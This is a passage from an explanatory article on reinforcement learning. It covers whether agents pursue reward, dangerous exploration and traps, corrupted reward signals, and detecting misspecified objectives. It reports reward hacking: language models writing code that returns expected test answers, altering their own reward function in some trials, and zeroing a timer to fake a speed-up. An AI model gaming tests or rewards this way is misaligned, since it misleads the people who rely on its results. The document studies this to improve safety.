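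Training selects for policies that score highly, and it selects equally strongly for those that pursue reward and those that pursue something that always comes with reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, a policy that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, yet people mostly pursue other things.

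Some algorithms are proven to eventually find the policy with the highest reward. According to the argument, however, those proofs depend on exploration that no real agent could carry out. They generally require the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly, including actions that would destroy it. A robot that never tries the reward button gets no reinforcement for pressing it.

But the robot might press the button by chance early in training, and the update would then make it more likely to press it again. The proposed solution is to keep the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do. A robot that already pursues tidiness would then have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it could make the robot stop pursuing tidiness. This depends on the robot learning to value tidiness first, and on how it explores, because a rule that forces random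 actions will sooner or later make it press the button.

The argument started from model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the agent doesn't plan with a model of its environment. The 2022 version suggested that its main lessons applied more generally, but a note added to it in 2023 limits its scope to those methods. The argument also makes an exception for the theoretical agent AIXI, which does maximise reward.

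Critics object that this scope leaves out the agents that matter most. They argue that an agent straightforwardly pursues reward if it simulates possible futures, scores them with a reward function and acts on the best one. Such an agent can plan to get a reward it has never received. Defenders agree about agents that choose actions mainly by searching directly for reward. But many planning systems, including the game-playing program AlphaZero, evaluate most simulated positions with a learned estimate of their value. These systems pursue high estimated value, which may differ from high reward. Critics reply that a deeper search reaches more finished games, where the actual result corrects the estimate.

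Model-free training can also produce a network that learns or plans internally. The language model that Rentschler and Roberts trained on slot machines did something like this, using remembered results to choose which machine to play next. We therefore can't tell how a trained policy makes decisions just from knowing that its training algorithm was model-free. A planning algorithm can also produce a policy that pursues something other than reward.

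By 2025, language models often found ways to score well without doing their tasks, for example by writing code that simply returned the answers a test expected. Many people called this reward hacking and took it as evidence against the 2022 argument. According to a defence published in December 2025, the term covers two kinds of behaviour. *Specification gaming* means satisfying the stated criteria in an unintended way, while *reward optimisation* means pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. Returning the expected answers is specification gaming, which the original argument did not cover.

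The defence also cites an Anthropic experiment that encouraged a language model to game its tasks in progressively more serious ways. The model later altered its own reward function in well under 1% of trials. This fits the claim that it wasn't mainly pursuing the reward signal, but it doesn't show that the model was indifferent to the signal. Even when a model writes that it wants a high reward, it may only mean that it wants to do the task well, or it may be imitating what people have written about AI.

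The 2022 argument rested partly on the assumption that a policy would learn other goals before it had any concept of reward. The defence withdrew this assumption because language models already know about reward from their training text, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. The defence therefore argues that reward optimisation is more likely than the original argument suggested, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

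The two behaviours are not always easy to distinguish. In one reported case, a model asked to speed up a program changed the timer so that it always showed zero. Whether this counts as tampering with the reward depends on whether the timer is part of the reward function or only supplies its input. A model that will do anything to make a task count as solved could also be dangerous for much the same reasons as one that pursues reward itself.

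Situations where reward and task completion conflict would provide better evidence. According to the December 2025 defence, its prediction would fail if, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, an ordinarily trained system chose more reward without completing the task, and if it also tried to influence the reward signal.

Changing the conditions could also show why a trained policy explores. Suppose a network has trained only on ten-round games and always tries U first. If it still tries U when its input shows that the game has only two rounds, too few to justify a trial, this suggests that training reinforced a habit. If it switches to K, it may be pursuing total reward, or something that always came with reward in training, such as a high score on a display. Experimenters could distinguish these only by testing the network where a high score on the display no longer comes with high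 reward.

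## When a suboptimal exploratory action is acceptable

An exploratory action can be the best choice on an agent's own beliefs and still be one that its designers should not allow. Whether to accept it depends mainly on four conditions:

- The agent can recover if the trial goes badly.
- The loss has a limit that the designers know.
- The information is worth the loss, and nobody can get it more cheaply.
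- The people who would bear the loss have accepted it.

In the ten-round example, trying U meets all of them as long as the trial affects only the agent's own score. A failed trial loses 0.5, and the agent can return to K in the next round. The agent gives up 0.2 on average for information worth 1.35, and it has no other way to learn what reward U gives.

A trial can fail to meet one condition and still be acceptable. When a car maker crashes a new model into a wall, the loss is permanent, but it is only one car and nobody is inside. A permanent loss is much harder to justify when it is large.

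### The ten-round example with a trap

Suppose a bad U not only pays 0 but also ends all later reward. Everything else stays the same, including the 30% chance that U is good. Trying U first now gives

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3

compared with 5 for always taking K. Waiting doesn't help, because with n rounds left U gives 0.3n and K gives 0.5n. In the original game, a 10% chance that U was good justified a trial with ten rounds left. Here the chance has to be above 50%, however long the game lasts.

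The usual exploration methods do badly in this version. Optimism tries U in round one, so it falls into the trap with probability 0.7. Thompson sampling with a new draw each round avoids U when it draws the hypothesis that U is bad, but otherwise tries U as if the trap didn't exist. It tries U at some point with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97, so it falls into the trap with probability 0.7 × 0.97 = 0.68. With ε = 0.1, ε-greedy picks U with probability 0.05 each round, so it falls into the trap with probability 0.7 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) = 0.28.

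| Method | Chance of trying U | Chance of the trap | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always K | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 40% | 28% | 4.51 |
| Thompson sampling | 97% | 68% | 3.45 |
| Optimism | 100% | 70% | 3.00 |

These four methods ranked in the opposite order in the original game. ε-greedy does better than the other two exploring methods only because it explores less in ten rounds. Over a hundred rounds, its chance of hitting the trap is also almost 70%.

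Always taking K is Bayes-optimal here, but Bayes-optimal agents don't always avoid traps. If U had a 60% chance of being good, trying it would give 6 on average, and the agent would accept a 40% chance of losing everything. That risk may be fine for points in a game, but if the trap stands for someone's death, the calculation is only as good as the number the reward function assigns to a death.

### Why most guarantees assume a way back

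Most exploration guarantees assume ergodicity, because an agent that can get back from any state loses only a limited amount of reward from a mistake. Trying a bad action loses some reward during the trial and more while the agent returns, but the agent is then in as good a position as before and knows more. If it needs few enough of these trials, its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

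A single trial that leads into a trap can reduce the reward in every later round, so the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least linearly.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by resetting the agent after each episode or by changing the definition of regret. Some definitions compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its present position. Under these definitions, a trapped agent has no further regret because all its options are equally bad. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) objects that good driving after a crash doesn't make up for the crash.

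Such guarantees can require dangerous behaviour. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to achieve these guarantees in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, for example because they keep taking random actions.

A way back is useful only if the agent can find it. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which one of two routes is certain to lead home, but the agent doesn't know which. They consider it unsafe for the agent to set out.

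They also show that a model averaged over several possibilities can understate danger. Suppose a robot in a ditch can either always climb out or never climb out, with equal probability. The averaged model gives it a 50% chance on every attempt, so it would almost certainly get out within ten attempts. In reality, it has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

Safety also depends on how often the agent takes an action. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone wrecks the robot on average once in every hundred trips. The safe route takes 20 steps.

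For a single trip, the direct route has the higher expected score, at 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points compared with 80 for the safe route. But a robot that always takes the direct route makes only 99 deliveries on average before someone destroys it, for a total of 8,910 points. The safe route has the higher expected total if the robot plans 23 or more trips. The single-trip comparison is misleading because it leaves out the deliveries that a destroyed robot can't make.

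### The Heaven or Hell problem

Without further assumptions, no agent can guarantee that it will avoid traps. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot know which is which before acting.

Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 per round, and the agent goes left with probability q. Its expected loss over T rounds is qT if Hell is on the left and (1 − q)T if Hell is on the right. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. No algorithm can avoid this, because the agent gets evidence about where Hell is only after it has chosen. Kosoy uses essentially the same example to show that sublinear regret can be impossible even when the agent has only two environments to tell apart.

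The trap version of the ten-round example is easier because the agent knows that K is safe. If it never tries U, it loses at most 0.5 per round. An agent that knows of no safe action needs help from outside its own trials, such as prior knowledge of the dangers or a mentor.

### Agents that have to try everything

A weaker performance guarantee doesn't remove the danger. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. The strong version requires that

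V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

with probability 1 as the history h grows. V^π(h) is the expected discounted reward of the agent's policy after that history, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V*(h) is the best value any policy could achieve from there. An agent in a trap can meet this standard because V* is low there too.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this standard is dangerous. They assume "no heaven", meaning that in the true environment the agent's value never approaches 1, the value of getting the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either see any given event happen or lose access to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

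The theorem doesn't depend on a particular definition of "destroyed", which could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. "Incapacitated" means that, from some time on, the agent never has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself with even a small fixed probability.

Cohen and colleagues call this "incapacity" because an advanced agent in the real world would normally have many ways to destroy itself, and removing them all would remove most of its abilities. They acknowledge that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself.

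The proof is short:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only a limited number of times, although it keeps getting the opportunity.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical until the agent tries the plan once more, and then gives the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes that extra attempt, so it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second environment, it keeps passing up a value of 1 while its own value stays lower, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.
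4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every such plan infinitely often. If a plan has at least a probability ε of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

With ε = 1%, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%.

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents whose average shortfall, rather than the shortfall itself, shrinks to zero. Either such an agent is destroyed, or the share of its time in which it could be destroyed shrinks to zero. The result covers an agent that uses Thompson sampling.

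The theorem applies to agents that must succeed in every computable environment, including one in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. If designers can rule out such environments, their agents need to explore less. For example, people can safely try an unfamiliar dish without knowing whether they will like it, because they already know it is very unlikely to poison them. But this works only if they already know enough to judge the danger. With a new drug they may not, and someone has to choose between taking a risk and not learning what the drug does.

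The theorem does not apply to a Bayes-optimal agent, because that agent can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/4 to the second action already giving 1, and 1/2 to it never doing so. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875.

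After a failed trial at step 100, however, the agent is 99% sure that the action will never give reward. Another trial would be worth at most 0.455, so the agent keeps to the safe action. If the other action starts giving reward at step 1,000, the agent will never find out. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to give up exploration that isn't worth the risk, and their proposal leaves exploration to a mentor.

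### Whether something is a trap depends on the hypotheses

How one divides uncertainty into hypotheses also affects regret and whether a state counts as a trap. In the trap version of the ten-round example, U is good or bad from the start. An informed agent would know which and earn 6.5 on average, as in the original game, so always taking K has an expected regret of 1.5. In a longer game, the regret grows by 0.15 per round.

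Now suppose that a random draw, with the same probabilities, decides the outcome when the agent first touches U. Even an informed agent can't predict the draw, so its best policy is to always take K, which therefore has zero regret. Always taking K is optimal here but counts as a failure to learn in the earlier case, although the agent faces the same chances in both.

This can happen in practice when scientists treat an event as random although a deeper theory would predict it. A gamble that is best given present knowledge could look suicidal to someone who knew the deeper theory. On this view, designers can't guarantee that an agent will avoid every trap, and should instead aim for one that acts well given the best available beliefs.

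This is a good objection to using regret to test whether an agent handles traps well. But the danger doesn't depend on how the problem is described, because in both versions an agent that tries U has a 70% chance of losing all later reward.

### Losses without a limit

A loss can be ruinous even when it leaves the agent's options unchanged. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that sees an input in each round and either abstains or commits to a policy it already has. Abstaining gives a reward of 0, while committing gives at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward can change by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. The agent therefore has less reason to trust the policy on inputs further from what it knows.

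Their first impossibility theorem shows that such an agent needs caution. If the average distance from the familiar input is infinite, then for some reward function, any algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. To prove this, let the reward for committing be 1 − L × distance. The expected loss in the first round is then at least L times the average distance, minus 1, which is infinite.

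An average distance can be infinite even though every input is a finite distance away. For example, the distance might be 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1/2 to the average, so the sum grows without bound. The theorem matters because standard bandit algorithms start by trying every arm at least once. Real losses are rarely infinite on average, but the example shows that rare, extreme cases can account for most of the expected loss from a careless trial.

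Their other theorem shows that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret if all inputs are at a distance T from the familiar one, where T is also the number of rounds. Take T = 100 and L = 1, and suppose that committing either always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 1 − 100 = −99, with equal probability. The agent can't tell which until it commits. If it never commits, it misses a total reward of 100 in the good case, so its regret averages 50 over the two cases. If it commits even once, it loses at least 99 in the bad case, so its regret averages at least 49.5. Both figures grow in proportion to T.

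A loss of 99 is disastrous in a game of 100 rounds, but an agent could make up for it over a million rounds. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed number of rounds, whereas a trap is permanent. They respond to the theorems with an algorithm that abstains on unfamiliar inputs.

Limiting each loss isn't enough if losses compound. Baumann and colleagues describe a betting game in which an agent starts with 100 and can stake everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads increases its wealth by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%. Betting everything maximises expected wealth, which grows by 5% per round.

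After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. The average is about 110, but three of the four leave the agent with less than it started with. After a hundred rounds, the average is about 13,000 and the median is about 0.5. A few agents with very large gains account for the average, while almost every agent is close to ruin. Policies trained with PPO lost money more slowly but still ended with less than they started with.

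Baumann and colleagues call such rewards non-ergodic because the average over many agents differs from what a single agent gets over a long run. The average may be the right measure for a company that pools the winnings of many agents, but it is a poor guide for a person who gets only one run.

### Finding a cheaper way to learn

Even when information is valuable, a direct trial may be a bad way to get it. In the trap version of the ten-round example, learning which kind of U the agent faces before trying it would increase the expected total by 6.5 − 5 = 1.5, whereas learning this by trying U in the first round reduces the expected total by 2.

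Suppose the agent can instead run the test that Thompson sampling did not choose, which gives a reward of 0.4 and reveals which kind of U it is. Testing first yields 6.25 in both versions of the game. In the original game, this is only 0.1 more than a direct trial yields. In the trap version, it is 3.25 more than a direct trial and 1.25 more than always taking K. The more dangerous the direct trial is, the more effort designers should put into finding a way to get the same information with less loss of reward.

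Simulations, small-scale experiments and existing records can serve as tests, but they can be wrong. If the test mistakes a bad U for a good one 10% of the time, the expected total is still about 5.94, but the agent has a 7% chance of ending up in the trap. Designers who can't accept that risk should find a better test or avoid U.

### Who bears the cost

An agent that maximises total reward ignores who gets it. Suppose each round of the original game, without the trap, affects a different person. If the agent tries U on the first person, that person can expect 0.3 rather than 0.5. The other nine gain 0.15 each on average from what the agent learns. The group's expected total rises by 1.15, but the first person expects to lose 0.2 and gets none of the benefit.

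If everyone chose for themselves, all ten would take K and nobody would learn what reward U gives. The other nine could each pay the first person about 0.022 to cover the expected loss of 0.2 from trying U. Even so, there is a 70% chance that U fails and the first person gets only the payment.

Clinical researchers face the same conflict. A common ethical requirement for randomised trials is *equipoise*, which means that experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. In the simplest case, a patient can then expect to do equally well on either treatment. For the first of the ten people to be in this position, U would need a 50% chance of yielding 1. That person would then lose nothing on average by trying U, and each of the others would gain 0.25 on average.

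For the group as a whole, however, a trial is worthwhile when the chance is above 1/11, or about 9%. Between 9% and 50%, the trial is better for the group but worse for the first person. Consent is particularly important in this range, because the designers can't honestly tell that person the trial is as good for them as the alternative.

Bandit designs reduce the burden by assigning more patients to the treatment that is doing better. Suppose two treatments work for 70% and 40% of patients. Splitting 100 patients equally leads to 15 fewer successes on average than giving everyone the better treatment. A design that gives the worse treatment to only 20 patients reduces this loss to 6.

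But early patients still take much of the risk, and the researchers get a less precise estimate of how much the treatments differ. Once the evidence clearly favours one treatment, there is no longer equipoise, and further exploration gives some patients a treatment that is probably worse for them.

Equal or better average results can also hide harm to individuals. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count a patient as harmed if the chosen treatment gives a worse outcome than a reference treatment would have given the same patient. The *harm rate* of treatment a compared with reference a′, for patients in state x, is

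HR = Pr(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

where Y is the outcome under each treatment. If U has a 60% chance of paying 1, it is better than K on average, but its harm rate is 40%.

In their illustration, four patients each need treatment twice. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but is worse than medication in half of the cases, a harm rate (HR) of 50%. Using surgery first and medication second lowers the total only to 29 and halves the harm rate to 25%. Their method therefore subtracts a penalty, β × HR, from the outcome and learns a policy from existing records.

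Li and colleagues tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. The results below assume that a patient's outcomes under two treatments are uncorrelated once the patient's state is known.

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.35 | 38.3% |
| Learned without a harm penalty | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Learned with β = 3 | 5.32 | 12.2% |
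| Learned with β = 5 | 5.11 | 8.1% |
| Learned with β = 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |

With β = 5, the harm rate is 70% lower than without a penalty, but the outcome is also 16% lower. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much weight one gives to avoiding individual harm, which users of the method must decide.

The harm rate also depends on the assumed correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments, which nobody can check because no patient receives both at the same time. Suppose outcomes under each treatment are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and one treatment is better by 1 on average. The harm rate is 24% if a patient's two outcomes are uncorrelated, but only about 1% if their correlation is 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations.

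The study is about policies learned from records, not about exploration. Its measure could still help people decide whether to accept a trial, because they may care about their chance of ending up worse off as well as the average result.

Consent from the person receiving a trial isn't enough if the trial can harm others. In the trap version, a failed trial on the first person takes away the reward of the nine who follow, so each of the ten can expect 0.3 instead of 0.5. Likewise, if a household robot might start a fire by pushing a wet mop into an electrical outlet, its owner can accept the risk to their own flat but can't accept it on behalf of the neighbours.

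## How an agent can detect that its assumed objective is wrong

An agent uses its assumed objective to judge how harmful an exploratory action would be. If that objective leaves out fires, the agent treats starting one as harmless, however carefully it weighs harms against benefits. Such an objective is *misspecified*, as is any set of candidate objectives that doesn't contain the one the designers want.

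Ordinary exploration doesn't reveal to an agent that its assumed objective is wrong. Suppose designers train an agent in small mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit, and the agent learns to pursue green arrows. They then move it to a large maze where the arrow and the exit are far apart. The agent explores the maze and learns its way around, but uses this knowledge to reach the arrow. It has no reason to visit both places to find out which one the designers meant. Some researchers therefore distinguish *capability exploration*, which teaches an agent how to reach a goal, from *objective exploration*, which teaches it what the goal should be.

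One reply is that the value of information covers both, if the agent is uncertain about its objective. Suppose the agent in the ten-round example already knows its score display shows 1 for U and 0.5 for K. It is 80% sure that the display matches what the designers want. If it doesn't match, U is worth nothing to them and K is still worth 0.5. Always choosing U is worth 8 on average over the ten rounds. If the agent can ask the designers first and get a truthful answer, the average rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, so the answer is worth 1. Trying U doesn't reveal whether the display matches what the designers want, because it shows 1 either way.

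The calculation is sound, but it needs sensible probabilities for the possible objectives. An agent cannot explore objectives properly without them, just as it cannot explore an environment properly without a prior. It is unclear which probabilities an agent should start with, or how designers could check that a trained agent has them.

### Why observed reward cannot expose its own errors

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, separate the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. In state s, the two are related by

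observed reward = C(s, true reward)

where C is a *corruption function*. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, C turns every true reward into 1. The same model covers badly chosen rewards, such as the points in a boat-racing game. An agent trained on the points learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

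If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can do well. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing each possible world with a mirror image that produces the same observations. Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes:

| Activity | Observed reward | True reward if the sensor is right | True reward if the sensor is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
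| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If the robot always chooses the shower, it loses nothing in one world and 0.4 per step in the other. If it always bakes, these losses are reversed. If it divides its time equally, it loses 0.2 per step in both worlds. No policy can guarantee a smaller loss, because the robot sees the same numbers in both. In general, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

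Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the theorem allows the observed reward to have no connection with the true one. They therefore add the favourable assumptions that the designers guarantee the sensor works in certain safe states and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that states with high true reward are common.

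A Bayesian agent that tries to maximise true reward can fail badly. With ten states outside the safe set, its worst-case loss approaches 0.9 per step, out of a maximum reward of 1. After exploring, the agent settles on the state whose observed reward is the best evidence of a high true reward, but in some world consistent with its observations, that state is corrupt and its true reward is almost zero. An agent with an accurate prior could still do well on average. If it does settle on a corrupt state, though, more observations of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake, because the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. For example, if a robot's reward reading is too high in the shower, nothing it observes in the kitchen would reveal the error.

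### A second source of evidence

If an agent's reward sensor malfunctions in the shower, people can still judge that state from outside it. Their corrections, demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands can therefore give the agent evidence about states other than the one it is in. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* reinforcement learning. Their examples include watching a supervisor act, learning values from stories and receiving an occasional careful evaluation.

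Suppose two states have true rewards of 0 and 1, and at most one state distorts the reward the agent observes there. An ordinary agent sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could then be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1), since either reading may be wrong. If the agent can observe both rewards from each state and sees (0, 1) both times, only (0, 1) remains possible, because any other answer would require both states to distort its observations.

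If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a safe state or from more than 2q states. With more than 2q observations, the correct ones always outnumber the corrupt ones. With one corrupt state, two matching observations are enough, and if the first two differ, a third shows which is correct.

The guarantee assumes that errors depend on where the agent is. This assumption suits faulty sensors but not a supervisor who makes the same mistake everywhere, because a majority vote cannot correct an error that all the observations share. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human irrationality probably needs different assumptions.

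Collecting the evidence also requires exploration. The agent in the proof wanders at random until it has observed every state's reward from every available viewpoint, so the proof requires that there are no traps. Even with only ten states, four actions and at most three steps on average between any two states, the upper bound on the time this takes is about 49 million steps.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

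Designers can also give an agent reason to doubt its assumed objective before anyone corrects the agent. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function that designers write down, called the *proxy*, as evidence about what they want rather than as a definition of it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as unknown to the agent, because that reward is too complex for designers to codify exactly.

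The central assumption of inverse reward design is that designers tend to choose a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. They may not have thought about how it would work anywhere else. Suppose rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the numbers of grass and dirt squares a robot crosses. The robot then reasons as follows:

1. It works out how it would behave in the training environment if it followed the proxy, and records the average features of that behaviour, φ.
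2. For each candidate set of true weights w, it calculates w · φ, the true reward that this behaviour would earn.
3. It compares this with what other proxies would have earned under w, since a designer who wanted w would probably have chosen one of the better ones.
4. It updates its prior P(w) to a posterior.

The result is

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ) / Z(w)

where β measures how good the robot thinks the designer is at choosing proxies, and Z(w) makes the comparison in step 3.

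In the main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map also includes lava, which the designer never considered, on 5% of its squares. Because the training map has no lava, every possible lava weight predicts the same training behaviour. If the robot initially considers lava weights of −1, 0 and 1 equally likely, it still does after seeing the designer's proxy reward. The robot can learn from the proxy what the designer thinks of grass, and also that the proxy contains no information about lava.

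How a robot acts on this result depends on how it plans. Suppose a shortcut crosses two lava squares and saves five steps, each worth 0.1. The average lava weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut and expects to gain 0.5. A robot that plans for the worst candidate goes around, because the shortcut would lose it 1.5 in that case. If the robot could ask about lava first, it would take the shortcut only when doing so increased its reward, and it would gain 1 on average. The question is therefore worth 0.5 to a robot that maximises expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning in their experiments and expected follow-up questions to be important in later work.

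The same reasoning helps when two signals agree in training but not afterwards. In another test, two sensors both identified the terrain correctly during training, but on the test map one identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. The robot couldn't determine which sensor's readings the designer had meant to base the reward on, so it went to a target that both sensors identified.

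Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also removed the lava label. The robot instead received 50 numbers describing each square, and the designer fitted a reward function to samples of dirt, grass and target squares. Inverse reward design still helped the robot avoid lava. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the three familiar types. The robot then had to explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels using weighted sums of the 50 numbers, which made it harder to find a suitable reward function and judge its uncertainty.

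This method detects that an objective is untested, not that it is wrong. A robot planning for the worst case would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The method also needs a prior that gives some weight to the true reward function or a good approximation of it. If no candidate is close to the true function, the posterior only shows which wrong candidate fits best.

### Leaving room for "neither"

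Suppose a robot considers two objectives, A and B, equally likely. A person corrects it three times. Each correction has a probability of 0.05 under A and 0.10 under B, and the corrections are independent given the objective. The posterior probability of B is then

0.10³ / (0.05³ + 0.10³) = 0.89

The robot is now fairly confident in B, although three such corrections would have only a 0.1% chance if B were true. Bayes' rule only compares A with B, so the robot's confidence doesn't show that either is a good explanation.

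We can add a third hypothesis, "neither", with a prior of 1%, under which each correction has a probability of 0.5. A and B share the other 99% equally.

| Corrections so far | A | B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 31.2% | 62.5% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 14.2% | 57.0% | 28.8% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 27.4% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 7.3% | 92.2% |

After three corrections, the robot assigns a probability of more than 50% to having missed something. A smaller prior on "neither" delays this conclusion, and a prior of zero prevents it. If "neither" starts at 0.01%, it reaches only 2% after three corrections and 75% after six.

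The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.5. "Neither" isn't a definite objective, so it is hard to determine what it predicts. If it instead spread its probability evenly over 20 possible corrections, each would have a probability of 0.05, and the probability of "neither" would fall to 0.2% after three corrections. The robot also can't simply reject any objective that gives its observations a low probability, because a correction recorded in enough detail is improbable even under the right objective. A practical method therefore needs a criterion for whether an objective explains a correction well.

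### When no candidate explains a person's corrections

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposes detecting a wrong objective from how efficiently people correct a robot. In its example, a person pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot's objective can include distance from the table but not distance from people. The push also brings the arm slightly closer to the table, so a standard learner infers that she wants the arm to stay lower.

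If that were what she wanted, however, she could have pushed straight down with much less effort. The robot measures this with

β̂ = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is her actual push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features in the same way, and k is the number of dimensions of a push. For an arm with seven joints, suppose ‖u*‖² = 1. If ‖u‖² = 1.1, β̂ is 35, and the known features explain the push well. If ‖u‖² = 10, β̂ is only 0.39, and the person probably meant something else.

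The robot then uses recorded pushes, whose purpose the researchers already know, to estimate the probability that the correction concerns something it already models. The lower this probability, the less the robot changes its objective. The recordings provide an estimate of what corrections look like when the robot's model is missing something, which the bare "neither" hypothesis lacked.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extend the approach to full demonstrations. Their robot assumes that the probability of a demonstration falls as its cost rises:

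P(demonstration | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost under θ)

Here θ is a candidate objective and β measures how closely the person seems to follow it. When β = 0, the person's actions look random. Most earlier methods fix β in advance, but this robot estimates θ and β together. If the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every θ, the robot can report a problem and ask for clarification.

Bobu and colleagues tested this on 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's candidate objectives combined efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

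| What people tried to show | Known to the robot? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | yes | the right objective, with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Avoid the person's body | no | low confidence in every objective |
| Avoid the person's body, from another starting position | no | from some demonstrations, high confidence that people meant the laptop |
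| Stay close to the table | yes | no clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right objective from all 12 together |

The third case is a serious failure, because the robot was confident and wrong. Some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so an objective the robot already had explained them well. Other people ignored the laptop, and combining all the demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence. In the fourth case, the robot expected people to lower the cup immediately and keep it low, but most lowered it gradually. The right objective was among those the robot could consider, but the robot initially had trouble recognising it.

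The main user study tested physical corrections with another 12 people, aged 18 to 30, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. Each person corrected the robot in four tasks. In two of them, the robot's model included the feature that needed correcting, which was the cup's height above the table or its angle, and in the other two it did not. The study compared a robot that learned from every correction with one that learned less from corrections its model couldn't explain.

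| Measure | Feature unknown to the robot | Feature known to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | lower with the cautious learner (p = 0.001) | no significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Total change in the learned weights | smaller with the cautious learner (p = 0.0025) | no significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot (p = 0.0046). They didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because the method only stops the robot from drawing a false conclusion about the features it already has, and doesn't teach it the missing feature.

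The study had only 12 participants, and the researchers told them which behaviour to aim for, so it didn't test people's own and possibly inconsistent preferences. A lack of significant differences in such a small sample also can't establish that the cautious method has no drawbacks when the objective is already among the candidates.

Giving the robot more candidate objectives can also make detection harder. With enough candidates, one will fit almost any single correction, and the robot may mistake a missing objective for slight human error. Bobu and colleagues conclude that such a robot needs enough varied corrections that no single candidate fits them all. Their method can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people behave.

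### What a robot's disobedience can reveal

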